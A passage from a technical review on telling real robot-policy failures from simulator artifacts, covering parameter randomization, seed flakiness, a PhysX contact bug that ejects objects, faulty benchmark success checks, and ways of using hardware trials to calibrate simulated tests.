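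| Range of friction coefficients | Share of the range in which the bottle slips | Failures in 40 runs | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, 0.28 to 0.36 | 93% | 37 | 80% to 97% | Pass |
| Guessed, 0.20 to 1.00 | 19% | 8 | 10% to 35% | Reject |

The robot is the same in both rows. The guessed range leads the team to discard a failure that is probably real, because measurement would have ruled out most of the values it covers. Guessing a narrow range can cause the opposite error. If the team had assumed 0.28 to 0.36 because the simulator's default was 0.30, and the real coefficient was 0.60, the failure would easily pass the screen but never occur on the robot.

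A team that starts with a wide range can plot the outcomes against each parameter. Here, the plot would show that the outcome depends only on whether friction is above or below 0.354. The team could then measure friction instead of running more simulations.

Forty runs are worth the extra computing time. Nine failures in ten runs would also give an estimated failure rate near 90%, but the interval would run from 60% to 98%.

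The same failure rate can also have different causes. A policy that fails in half of all runs may fail every time in half of the worlds, so the robot will either always fail or never fail. It may instead fail half the time in every world, and the robot will then fail in about half of its trials. Running several policy seeds in each sampled world distinguishes these cases. The interval should then treat each world as one observation, because five runs with the same friction provide little information about other friction values.

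### What happened when researchers varied the physics

SIMPLER's results were fairly stable when Li and colleagues changed simulated physical properties. They varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction coefficient from 0.25 to 2. Individual policies' success rates changed by up to 15%, but the correlation between simulated and real success stayed between 0.957 and 0.990 across six policies. Changing the friction in a cabinet's joints also made little difference to the correlation.

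These results concern how policies rank over many trials, which is easier to preserve than the outcome of a single scene. The difference appeared when Li and colleagues rebuilt their tests in Isaac Sim. One version of RT-1, an early policy from Google, picked up the can in 85% of real attempts. With randomized visuals, it succeeded in 90% of attempts in SAPIEN, SIMPLER's original simulator, and in 41% in Isaac Sim. The correlation across policies was still above 0.95 in both simulators. Li and colleagues concluded that the choice of simulator was not critical for these tasks. That is reasonable for ranking policies, but a screen in Isaac Sim would have recorded failures in many scenes that the robot could handle. Both simulators run on PhysX, so the comparison does not test a change of physics engine.

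Later work found the same pattern with newer policies. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues built simulated scenes from short videos of real ones and measured the physical parameters. They then varied controller gains by 10% in either direction, and friction and mass by 20%. The correlation between simulated and real performance remained at least 0.76, compared with an average of 0.83 in their main experiments, but every policy scored lower in simulation.

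The drop means that randomization can itself cause failures during a screen, so the team should run the control scenes with the same random values and compare their failure rate with the candidate's.

An artifact can also persist when parameters change. In the flying-can case, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket without a robot. In PhysX, it flew out from 91% of them when it weighed 10 grams and from 90% at 100 grams. A screen that varied only the mass would have mistaken this artifact for a real failure with high confidence. Capping the separation speed, a solver setting, does change the result.

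### Varying the images while the physics stays fixed

If friction and lighting change together and a failure disappears, the team cannot tell which change removed it. The team should therefore hold the physical settings constant while it varies the images. The contacts may still change, because the policy moves the robot differently when it receives different images, but the change in images must then be the cause.

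Li and colleagues made such changes one at a time for two versions of RT-1, one of which Google had trained with image augmentation (random alterations to the training images). They compared the effects with real-world results from an earlier study by Xie and colleagues. The table gives the average size of the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Change | Without augmentation: simulated | Without augmentation: real | With augmentation: simulated | With augmentation: real |
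|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

The camera was the most important factor for both versions in simulation and on hardware, but simulation greatly understated the effect of table texture on the version without augmentation.

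Lighting changed so few outcomes that most failures, real or not, would persist under different lighting, so persistence is weak evidence that a failure is real. Tilting the camera, however, cut one version's success at picking up a can from 92% to 5% in one position and 28% in another. With the camera in either position, most scenes would produce a failure and seem to confirm the candidate. A team should move the simulated camera only as far as its calibration error on the real robot.

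Changing textures in simulation can reveal weaknesses that also appear on hardware. Another policy, Octo-Base, had a simulated success rate of zero to 29% at picking up the can, depending on how the simulator colored the robot's arm. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's real success rate fell from 29% to zero. The rate for RT-1-X, which had seemed less sensitive in simulation, fell from 76% to 52%.

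Matching the images to the real scene nevertheless worked better than randomizing them. Li and colleagues pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the textures of the objects and the arm. Across three tasks, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.924 with matched images and 0.778 with randomized ones. Octo-Base picked up the can in 29% of real attempts, 17% of matched simulations and less than 1% of randomized ones. Because this policy nearly always failed in the randomized scenes, almost any candidate failure would persist there. Widely randomized visuals have the same weakness as a guessed friction range, since both include many conditions unlike those around the robot.

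Changing one texture at a time can mislead too. One version of RT-1 opened drawers in 82% of real attempts and in 70% of simulated attempts that matched the whole scene. With a real background but unadjusted textures, it succeeded in 59%. Adjusting the drawer's texture but not the arm's lowered this to 44%. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between parts of the image hurt the policy. The team should recheck any failure that appears after a single texture change in a fully matched scene.

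Many newer policies use a camera that moves with the robot's wrist, and pasted photographs do not work for such a camera. Jain and colleagues instead reconstructed the scene from a two-to-five-minute video as a large collection of colored disks, called Gaussian splats, that a renderer can draw from any angle. They compared this with ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light, and with scenes stripped of textures. All the versions predicted real performance reasonably well, and splats did best.

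The researchers had fine-tuned the policies in that comparison on about 350 simulated demonstrations. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was too low to rank policies accurately. The result therefore has the same limitation for screening as the tests with retrained driving networks.

A preprint of the same work, *PolaRiS* (2025), includes an experiment meant to separate visual from physical errors. In one condition, a policy received real camera images while the real arm followed joint positions computed by the simulator, and performance did not drop. In the other, the policy received simulated images while the simulated arm followed the real arm's movements, and performance fell by about 25% over three tasks. The researchers inferred that images were the main source of error. However, the objects were real in the first condition and simulated in the second, so simulated contact may have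 caused part of the drop. The experiment supports varying the images but does not show that contact parameters matter less.

### Scene seeds, policy seeds and numerical differences

Robot researchers use "seed" for more than one source of randomness. Besides the policy seed, a scene seed determines where the objects start. Even when both seeds are fixed, small numerical and timing differences can change the outcome, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* lists image rendering as another possible cause.

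A team can separate these sources by releasing them one at a time:

1. Rebuild the scene and replay the recorded commands. A different outcome points to the physics or the scene setup.
2. Run the policy again with the same scene and policy seeds. This adds any numerical differences in the rendered images and the neural network.
3. Change only the policy seed. This adds the policy's random choices.

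Changing the scene seed creates a different scene, so it can show whether the policy also fails in similar arrangements, but not whether the original failure persists.

Two runs of a benchmark with the same seed can start from different scenes. Zhou and colleagues found that a common version of LIBERO places fixtures with a random generator that the seed does not control, so they had to save the fixture positions and restore them before each replay.

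They ran LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions, twice on 40 RoboTwin tasks. The two passes shared 675 scene seeds, and the outcome was the same for 629 of them (93%) and different for 46. The second pass used different graphics processors and newer versions of the benchmark code, so the differences may not all be due to chance.

The 93% agreement rate is weak evidence that failures repeat, because LingBot-VA rarely failed. It failed in about 9% of episodes across all 50 RoboTwin tasks. At that rate, each pass over these 675 seeds would have had about 62 failures, and the 46 disagreements would mean that about 23 of the failures in each pass, more than a third, were successes in the other. If the failure rate was lower, that share would be higher.

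The variation was much greater on the task of placing a can in a basket, which Zhou and colleagues ran three times. Of the 37 seeds that appeared in these runs, 15 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Someone comparing policies would have seen similar scores, with 23, 24 and 20 successes out of 30, even though the three lists of failures were rather different.

These differences probably began with the commands that the policy issued. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded commands of 96 failures on RoboTwin, every replay matched the original exactly, and so did 25 replays on another machine. But PhysX, the physics engine, could turn a small difference in commands into a different result. It threw the can in 37 of the 90 episodes, and 16 of those still counted as successes, in some cases because the can landed back in the basket. A failure that appears with only some policy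 seeds can therefore still be an artifact.

Driving researchers have met the same problem, which software engineers call flakiness. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found it common across two open-source simulators and five test setups. They also trained classifiers to recognize flaky tests from a single run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* reports few remedies beyond discarding the affected tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its test cases that gave inconsistent results. One reason for such caution, given in *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated drives, is that the test code can cause flakiness without any fault in the driving software.

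If a policy also draws random noise when it runs on the robot, its real failures will often be intermittent, so discarding tests with inconsistent results makes less sense. A better approach is to estimate the failure rate over many policy seeds and use it to plan the hardware trials. If a policy fails on a candidate test in 40% of simulated runs and the real rate is the same, five robot trials have a 92% chance of showing the failure at least once.

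## The case for inspecting the physics of each failure

When a failure does not recur in a second simulator, the team still does not know why the results differ. The first engine may have miscalculated a contact, the team may have rebuilt the scene incorrectly, or the policy may have performed poorly on unfamiliar images. Sorokin and colleagues reran thousands of failing driving tests and could still only suggest why some failures appeared only in BeamNG.

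A simulator can record everything that happens in an episode, including the speed of every object and the force at every contact. The case for inspection is that a team should examine this record before running the episode in another engine. The flying can's sudden jump in speed, for example, is an error no matter what other simulators do with the same scene. The team can do this in the simulator where it found the failure. If the team finds the cause, it can also fix the engine and remove every failure of that kind.

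### Recording an episode and flagging impossible motion

Zhou and colleagues' tool, SimuGuard, attaches to a benchmark's own evaluation program. Before each physics step, it stores the commands that drive the robot's joints. After the step, it stores the position and velocity of every object and, for each pair in contact, the impulse and the depth of overlap. An ejection takes a single step of 4 milliseconds, which falls between two camera frames, so a video shows the can in flight but not what launched it. Recording does not disturb the simulation; the 59 object trajectories the researchers compared were identical with the tool on and off.

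A detector then searches the record in three stages, using the same thresholds for every task.

1. It looks for sudden motion at a contact. The object must have touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, be moving faster than 0.5 meters per second, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 meters per second in one step. Within 240 milliseconds it must also travel at least 4 centimeters and either fly free or collide violently with its container.
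2. It removes falls. An object that drops through a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, and the detector keeps only objects that move more than 1.5 times as fast. After a drop of 10 centimeters, for example, free fall gives 1.4 meters per second, so the object would have to exceed 2.1.
3. It removes motion that the robot causes through another object. If the robot shoves a basket, the bread inside moves too. The detector therefore discards the event unless the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as whatever was carrying it.

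The second stage matters most when a task involves dropping things. In one task that involves putting bottles into a bin, it removed all 20 events the first stage had flagged. On 60 episodes that people also judged, it increased the number of episodes where the detector agreed with them from 39 to 58.

### Replaying the episode with one change

A flag does not show that the strange motion caused the failure. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects partly inside the floor or table, and MuJoCo pushes them out. The objects come to rest before the policy acts, and π0.5 succeeded about as often from these states (96.2%) as from the others (94.8%). Zhou and colleagues test whether an artifact determined the outcome by replaying the episode without the objects being pushed out.

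Each replay issues the recorded commands from the first step because PhysX cannot restore the contact information it keeps between steps. Restarting from a saved state just before the ejection would be quicker, but trajectories restarted this way drifted, sometimes by centimeters. MuJoCo's solver starts from an earlier solution, which LIBERO's code alters, so its starting values also have to be restored. All 400 LIBERO replays that restored the recorded values were exact, compared with none of the 33 that did not.

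The researchers then change one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, so that everything earlier stays identical to the recording. When they instead made the same kinds of change from the first step, they also rescued failures that contained no artifact, so a rescue was no longer evidence that the ejection had caused the failure.

LingBot-VA, the video-predicting policy, had 21 failures that contained an artifact in the can-in-basket task. The table shows the results when the researchers replayed these failures with one change. The speeds in the table also include replays of 16 successful episodes that contained an artifact.

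| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

The number of rescued failures is, by itself, a poor guide to what caused them. With more solver iterations, the can usually still flew out at high speed, but 12 episodes succeeded. In a separate test, the researchers left the physics unchanged and let the policy take over one second before the artifact, and 10 of the 21 episodes succeeded. Only capping the separation speed kept the can slow, so that change identifies the mechanism.

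For their final scores, Zhou and colleagues applied the cap only to the ejected object and only for 0.3 seconds. This cap changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an artifact. Across five container tasks, it turned 21 of 40 flagged failures into successes and 10 of 19 flagged successes into failures. A screening team could reasonably discard those 21 failures, since the policy's commands complete the task once the ejection is removed. The other 19 failures remain undecided, because the recorded commands cannot adjust to the object's new position.

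### A threshold in the collision code

The 40 flagged failures, all with an ejection, were 91% of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these five tasks. The tasks all involve putting objects into thin-walled baskets or bowls. On the benchmark's other 45 tasks, 12 of 146 failures contained an artifact. A second policy, HyVLA, showed the same pattern, with artifacts in 6 of 10 failures on the container tasks and in none of 38 on six other tasks.

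RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations fail in the same way. The scripts read the true positions of the objects from the simulator, so perception errors cannot cause these failures. The benchmark skips any seed on which its script fails, and it skipped 22 on the can task. Sixteen of the demonstrations on those seeds contained an ejection, and 13 of the 16 succeeded with the separation speed capped.

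The recordings also showed that the ejections came from false contacts. At the moment of ejection, PhysX typically reported that the can and basket overlapped by 21.5 millimeters. But in the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces involved were a median of 15 millimeters apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 millimeter during the step. Removing a 21.5-millimeter overlap in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 meters per second, which is close to the 4.36 meters per second that the can typically gained.

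PhysX finds the closest points between two convex pieces with a method called GJK, which improves its estimate by working through a series of small triangles. It discards a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* as too thin to use if

|*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where lengths are in meters and the left side is the square of twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two equal sides, this rules out any with sides shorter than about 1.9 centimeters, which is an ordinary size for a piece of basket wall. After discarding such a triangle, the method can stop early with the wrong points. The contact code then measures to the far side of the wall and reports the gap plus the wall's thickness as a depth of overlap.

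RoboTwin uses PhysX 5.3.1. Version 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which shrinks the limiting side to about a third of a millimeter. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions. With the old threshold, the code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. The new threshold removed them all and left four real contacts unchanged. When they changed only the threshold inside the simulator, artifacts appeared in 1 of 60 scripted demonstrations involving cans, down from 18.

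The strongest evidence that the artifacts had caused failures comes from new episodes run with the repaired engine. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes on the container tasks, up from 89 before the repair, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. HyVLA improved from 269 to 290 successes out of 300. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA scored 719 out of 780 with the repair and 721 without it, so the repair did not simply make every task easier.

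The researchers also tested five models on a real two-armed robot. The rank correlation between simulated and real success was 0.40 with the released engine and 0.97 with the repaired one. Each model had only 30 real trials, and four of the five scored between 20 and 24, so chance could have determined much of their order. The trials compared the models' overall performance and did not recreate particular simulated failures.

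NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX documents this kind of ejection in an entry called "Overlapping objects explode", which explains that the engine tries to resolve an overlap in a single step and recommends limiting the separation speed. However, the entry describes objects that actually overlap, so a team that had read it would have had no reason to suspect a can 15 millimeters from the wall.

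### How other screens would have handled the flying can

Zhou and colleagues also tested other settings and engines in the experiment with 300 can positions, where extra mass had made no difference in PhysX. The can starts out overlapping the basket, so the experiment tests how each engine removes an overlap. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 meter per second and moved at least 4 centimeters.

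| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
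| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, shorter time constant | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

Switching engines would have exposed this artifact, but raising the solver iterations would have hidden it as effectively as adding mass did. The can left almost twice as fast when the researchers raised both the position and velocity iterations, although NVIDIA suggests that more velocity iterations may help with exploding objects.

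The second engine's settings also matter. MuJoCo's time constant determines how gradually it removes an overlap, and shortening it from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised the share of throws from 5% to 42%. With its default settings, Bullet behaved like MuJoCo and pushed the can out of a 20-millimeter overlap at about 1 meter per second, but with stronger error correction it pushed the can out at 10 meters per second. A team that stiffens MuJoCo's contacts to match PhysX therefore loses some of the difference that makes the second engine useful.

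The comparison is less clear when the policy runs the whole task. In those runs, increasing the can's mass from 10 to 100 grams raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 74% to 96%, presumably because the policy handled the can differently and fewer false contacts arose. A screen that included the 100-gram can would therefore have discarded many of these failures, but without revealing their cause. A screen that varied the mass by only 20% would not have tested a can that heavy.

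### What inspection misses

The detector was accurate on the can task, which led to its discovery. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, but none of 20 clips chosen to look suspicious. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, most flags were false alarms. One of the researchers watched 100 flagged episodes from each and estimated that 26% of flags on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo were real artifacts. Many of RoboLab's false alarms came from a shelf rack sliding on a table. The detector missed only one artifact in 200 unflagged episodes.

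The type of contact helps distinguish real artifacts from false alarms. If the reported overlap grows by much more than the objects moved, the contact is probably an artifact, as it was for 15 of 18 such flags on RoboDojo. Among flags for overlaps shallower than 3 millimeters, only 8 of 62 were artifacts. Ignoring these shallow overlaps would raise the share of flags that are real artifacts from 30% to 65%, but would discard 29% of the flagged artifacts.

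Some artifacts involve no sudden motion, including the one that the detector missed, a remote control stuck to an open gripper. The researchers wrote a separate rule that flags an object if it touches only the fingers half a second after the gripper opens and then travels at least 10 centimeters with them. It flagged 179 of 4,800 RoboLab episodes, and half of the 20 clips they checked showed an object sticking to the gripper or passing through it. Each new kind of artifact may need its own rule, and someone has to notice the first case before writing one.

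A plausible recording can also come from a simulation with the wrong parameters. If the simulated fingertips are more slippery than the real ones, a bottle slides out of the gripper without violating any law of physics. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that correcting unrealistic object masses moved one policy from 21 percentage points behind a faster version of itself to 5 points ahead. Inspecting contacts for impossible motion would not reveal incorrect friction or mass, unrealistic lighting, or a missing motor delay.

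Finding the cause does not always lead to a simple repair. Capping the separation speed for whole episodes cut HyVLA's success rate at placing objects in a basket from 95% to 45%, a larger drop than LingBot-VA's. The better threshold avoids this problem but fixes only one source of ejections. When a heavy cube lands on a light one in simulation, the overlap is real, but PhysX still ejects the light cube at 63 meters per second. RoboDojo computes contacts on a graphics processor, where PhysX also reports false contacts that the researchers have not traced to their source. MuJoCo occasionally makes such errors too, and once reported that a mug and a microwave plate overlapped by 243 millimeters when its own distance calculation gave 1.4 millimeters.

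### Failures that come from the success check

A success check can mislabel an episode even when the simulated physics is correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checks of 142 tasks in RoboTwin, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*. They call an episode a silent failure if it satisfies the instruction but the check rejects it, and a phantom success if it doesn't satisfy the instruction but the check accepts it. A search for robot failures would wrongly flag a silent failure as a candidate, since the robot did what it was instructed to do.

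SimAudit uses a language model to read the instruction and the check's code separately, then propose up to four situations in which the two would give different results. The model writes a short program to create each situation in the simulator, by moving the robot where possible, and SimAudit runs the unmodified check on it. A second model, without access to the code, judges from several camera views whether the robot carried out the instruction.

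The language model proposed 568 situations, and the check gave the predicted verdict in 183. The image review rejected about two thirds of those, often because the situation required the program to place an object where no robot could have left it. After the researchers merged duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained. Two people examined each defect and agreed that the verdict was wrong.

| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
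|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

Most silent failures came from requirements missing from the instruction. One RoboDojo check rejects the digit 8 if the robot has rotated it by 180 degrees, although it looks the same. In RoboTwin, a policy put a stapler on its mat as instructed but failed because the stapler was rotated by 5 degrees. Other errors came from checks that rely on the commanded gripper opening. RoboTwin counts an object as released only if the command exceeds 0.8, so if the last command was 0.7, the trial fails even when the cup is standing on its coaster and the arm has moved away.

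To see how often this affects real policies, Song and colleagues scored the same episodes with the original and repaired checks. On RoboDojo, the repair reversed between 1.0% and 13.0% of a policy's recorded failures. These figures cover only the 11 tasks where the audit had found a defect, so the share for the whole benchmark would be lower. On RoboTwin, where they ran all 50 tasks, the share was at most 3.9%. The policies' ranking did not change on any of the three benchmarks. A search for failures is more vulnerable to faulty checks than a ranking is, because an optimizer can concentrate on the few tasks that have them.

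Phantom successes hide real failures from the search. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to press a bell, but the success check accepts contacts that the simulator reports across an air gap of up to 2 centimeters. When the check was repaired, the X-VLA policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. The original check had counted its missed presses as successes, so no later screen could have recovered them.

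Chen and colleagues inspected seven benchmarks by hand and found 22 bugs, some of which affect the scene or the instruction. In one task, the instruction is "turn on the stove", but the check requires the stove to be off. In another, the benchmark replaces a living-room table with a kitchen scene but keeps the old object positions, so the objects fall from midair and bounce away. In some RoboCasa tasks, restoring a saved success produces a failure because the check still uses target positions from a different scene. This last bug is particularly dangerous for screening because the team must restore a candidate's scene before every further test.

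### What inspection costs and when to do it

Recording with SimuGuard adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds to each physics step in RoboTwin's simulator. The 96 RoboTwin failures that Zhou and colleagues replayed averaged about 25,000 steps, so recording one of average length adds three to five minutes of computing. The overhead is smaller in LIBERO, at 23% of running time, and in Isaac Sim, at 3% to 7%. Since the replays are exact, a team could save only the seed and commands during its search and record the contacts when it replays a candidate.

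The larger burden is the time people spend reviewing clips. At the rates found on RoboLab and RoboDojo, someone has to watch three or four flagged clips to find one real artifact. A team can reduce this work by looking at plots before videos, as Chen and colleagues did. They plotted each object's path with the region that counts as success, and watched a video only if they saw a possible problem in the plot. Recording video for every RoboTwin episode would have increased the time per episode from 86 to 160 seconds.

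Auditing a task's success check with SimAudit costs $0.78 in model fees and takes 18 minutes. The result applies to every candidate from that task, so a team should run the audit before the search begins. Testing in a second engine cannot reveal a faulty check if the team copies that check along with the scene.

When a failure involves a thin-walled container, a tight insertion or an object that moves after the robot lets go, the team should inspect the physics before doing any work on a second engine, because the inspection may make the port unnecessary. If the policy misses the object or lets it slip at an ordinary speed, the recording will probably show nothing physically impossible, and the team can go straight to varying the parameters or changing the engine. When several candidate failures share one simulator error, the team should fix it and repeat the search.

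## The case for learning from hardware trials which failures to test

Persistence tests and contact records are limited because neither involves the real robot. Suppose a bottle slides out of the simulated gripper in two engines, at every plausible friction value and without any impossible motion. The real gripper may still hold the bottle because it presses harder than its model does, and only a trial on the robot can show whether it will.

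The team can also learn from a trial about candidates it has not tried. If every simulated slip in the first twenty trials recurs on the robot and none of the simulated ejections do, the team has reason to trust the next slip and doubt the next ejection. On this view, the team keeps its simulated tests but uses robot results to decide how much each test should count.

### The transferability approach

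*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes how to learn a simulator's limits from about ten robot tests. The robot had four legs and eight motors, and two parameters determined how the legs swung. The researchers scored each gait by the distance the robot walked in ten seconds. The best gait found using simulation alone covered 1.29 meters in simulation but 0.41 meters on the robot.

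Because the gaits varied in only two numbers, the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 runs on the robot and 5,500 in the Bullet engine. The simulated map had four main peaks, and the real one had one important peak. The maps matched around part of one peak, where the simulated and real gaits also looked alike. Elsewhere, gaits that went far in simulation barely moved the robot, mostly because the engine modeled slipping feet poorly.

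The transferability approach assumes that a simulator is accurate for some behaviors and inaccurate for others, and that a model can learn which are which. It works as follows:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot.
3. Measure how far the robot's real path departs from its simulated path.
4. Fit a model that predicts this gap from the simulated run, using the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
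5. Continue the search with two goals, a long simulated distance and a small predicted gap.

Cully and Mouret (2013) report in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* that, after 11 robot tests, the resulting gait walked 1.19 meters in simulation and 1.09 meters on the robot. The best possible gaits covered about 1.5 meters in either setting, so the researchers gave up some distance for a gait that transferred to the robot.

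Mouret and colleagues also tried to predict the walking distance itself from a few robot tests, but this did no better than optimizing directly on the robot. They argue that predicting distance amounts to learning the mechanics of a walking robot from scratch, whereas a simple rule can often identify where a simulator goes wrong. For instance, a limit on body height would catch the many simulated robots that leap unrealistically when they hit the ground. A limit on an object's speed after release would catch the flying can.

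### What must change for failures

Mouret and colleagues designed their method to select good controllers, and a team needs only one. The team can avoid every gait that the simulator handles badly and lose only a little speed. A team looking for failures wants to find all the serious ones, including those that are hard to simulate. Slipping and jamming cause trouble in simulators, but they also cause real robots to drop things. A screen that favored only accurately simulated behavior would discard many real contact failures along with the simulator artifacts.

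The measurement in step 3 also has to change. The team should record whether the same failure occurs on the robot instead of comparing paths, and the model should predict the probability that it will occur. Useful inputs would include the type of failure, the objects involved, the highest speed after a contact and the results of the persistence tests.

A team must also not assume that every simulated failure would happen on the real robot. *Combining Simulations and Real-robot Experiments for Bayesian Optimization of Bipedal Gait Stabilization* (2018) tuned the walk of a two-legged robot with about one real trial for every five simulations, or every nine when tuning four settings. The real robot never fell, because the researchers ruled out any setting that made the simulated robot fall, but this also meant they could not discover which simulated falls were artifacts. A team screening failures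 has to test some simulated failures on the robot, including a few that its screen would have rejected.

Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, used robot trials to learn about failures, though in scenes where the simulation had predicted success. In one task, an arm pushed a T-shaped block onto a target. The simulation included the block and the pushing tool but not the arm, so it missed failures caused by the arm's limited reach. The researchers simulated 900 starting positions at several noise levels and ran ten robot trials from positions where the simulation predicted success. They fitted a model to the results, then ran ten more trials where the updated model still predicted success.

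On 20 random test positions for the arm, the share of real failures that the model predicted rose from 11% with simulated data alone to 89% with hardware trials added. For a small racing car, whose simulation left out sideways slip, 30 hardware trials raised the share from 36% to 100%. Judging from the percentages, the tests included only nine real failures for the arm and eleven for the car, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance alone.

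These trials corrected a simulator that missed real failures, but a screen has to rule out simulated failures that do not happen on the robot. The study is little help with that, because its model was trained on simulated failures that were never checked on the robot. For the arm, the share of real successes that the model predicted correctly fell from 91% to 82%. The study does show why a team should run some trials outside its list of candidates. No search in simulation can find a failure that the simulator does not model, such as the loose cables and dropped data packets that *RADIUM* (2024) gives as examples.

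### Correcting an average with a few real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues use a statistical method called prediction-powered inference in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The team runs the policy in *n* scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and in *N* more scenes in simulation only. If *Y* is a real score and *f* a simulated one, the simplest form of the estimate is

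(1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) + (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ

where the first sum covers the paired scenes and the second covers the others. The first term, called the rectifier, is the average gap between reality and simulation. If a policy succeeds in 60% of the extra simulated scenes, and its real success rate on the paired scenes is 8 percentage points below its simulated one, the estimate is 52%.

With 60 paired trials, the researchers needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials to get an equally narrow confidence interval. The reduction depends on the correlation between the paired scores, which was 0.72 for a policy trained on a single task and 0.59 for π₀, a general-purpose policy. When the researchers left out one of π₀'s four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. That position was harder than the others both on the robot and in simulation, which probably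 explains most of the original correlation.

An accurate average failure rate does not show which simulated failures are real. Suppose the policy is tested in 40 scenes, each run both in simulation and on the robot. It fails in ten scenes in both settings, in three only in simulation and in three others only on the robot. The simulated failure rate is exactly right, so the rectifier is zero, but three of the 13 simulated failures are artifacts. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the same warning for driving, where simulated and real tests can produce similar failure rates while detecting very different failures.

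Badithela and colleagues say that predicting the real outcome from one specific starting position is "extremely challenging". They obtained their correlations partly by averaging. Each simulated score combined 20 starts within a two-centimeter square, and each real score for the single-task policy combined five starting positions. A candidate failure is a single scene, so much of that averaging isn't possible.

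A team can use prediction-powered inference to estimate how many of its candidate failures would occur on hardware. For example, the team could assign a predicted probability to each of 200 candidates, test a random 30 on hardware, and correct the average prediction by the average error on those 30. This gives an estimate of the base rate, with a confidence interval, which the team can use as the starting point for scoring individual candidates.

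### Multi-fidelity search

A multi-fidelity search looks for individual failures using tests that differ in accuracy and in the effort they require. Early versions combined simulation with robot experiments to tune controllers. For example, *Virtual vs. Real* (2017) weighed the information expected from each experiment against the effort it required. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) found driving failures in a simple simulator, then adapted them to a more detailed one that needs more computation.

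Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, choose the scene and the simulator together. They score each run by its safety margin, which is negative when the controller fails. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin in untested scenes and estimates its own uncertainty, connects the simulators through

ρᵢ(*e*) = ηᵢ ρᵢ₋₁(*e*) + gapᵢ(*e*)

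where ρᵢ(*e*) is the margin of scene *e* in simulator *i*, ηᵢ scales the result from the next cheaper simulator, and the gap is the remaining difference. The next test is the combination of scene and simulator that offers the most information about the worst scene per unit of cost. If a robot trial were the most accurate level and cost 200 times as much as a simulation, it would have to offer 200 times as much information.

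All the levels in that study were simulators, but for a single candidate, the model provides the prediction for the most accurate system and the measure of uncertainty that a screen needs. The prediction assumes that similar scenes have similar margins. This assumption can fail at a contact, where moving a can by a millimeter may determine whether it catches on the rim of a basket.

Another method corrects the simulated results separately in each neighborhood of similar scenes. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a network on the costly tests run so far and use it to predict the outcomes of scenes near the candidate. They then use simulated results to adjust the average prediction. The adjustment is large where the simulated results and the network's predictions vary together, and close to zero where they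 do not.

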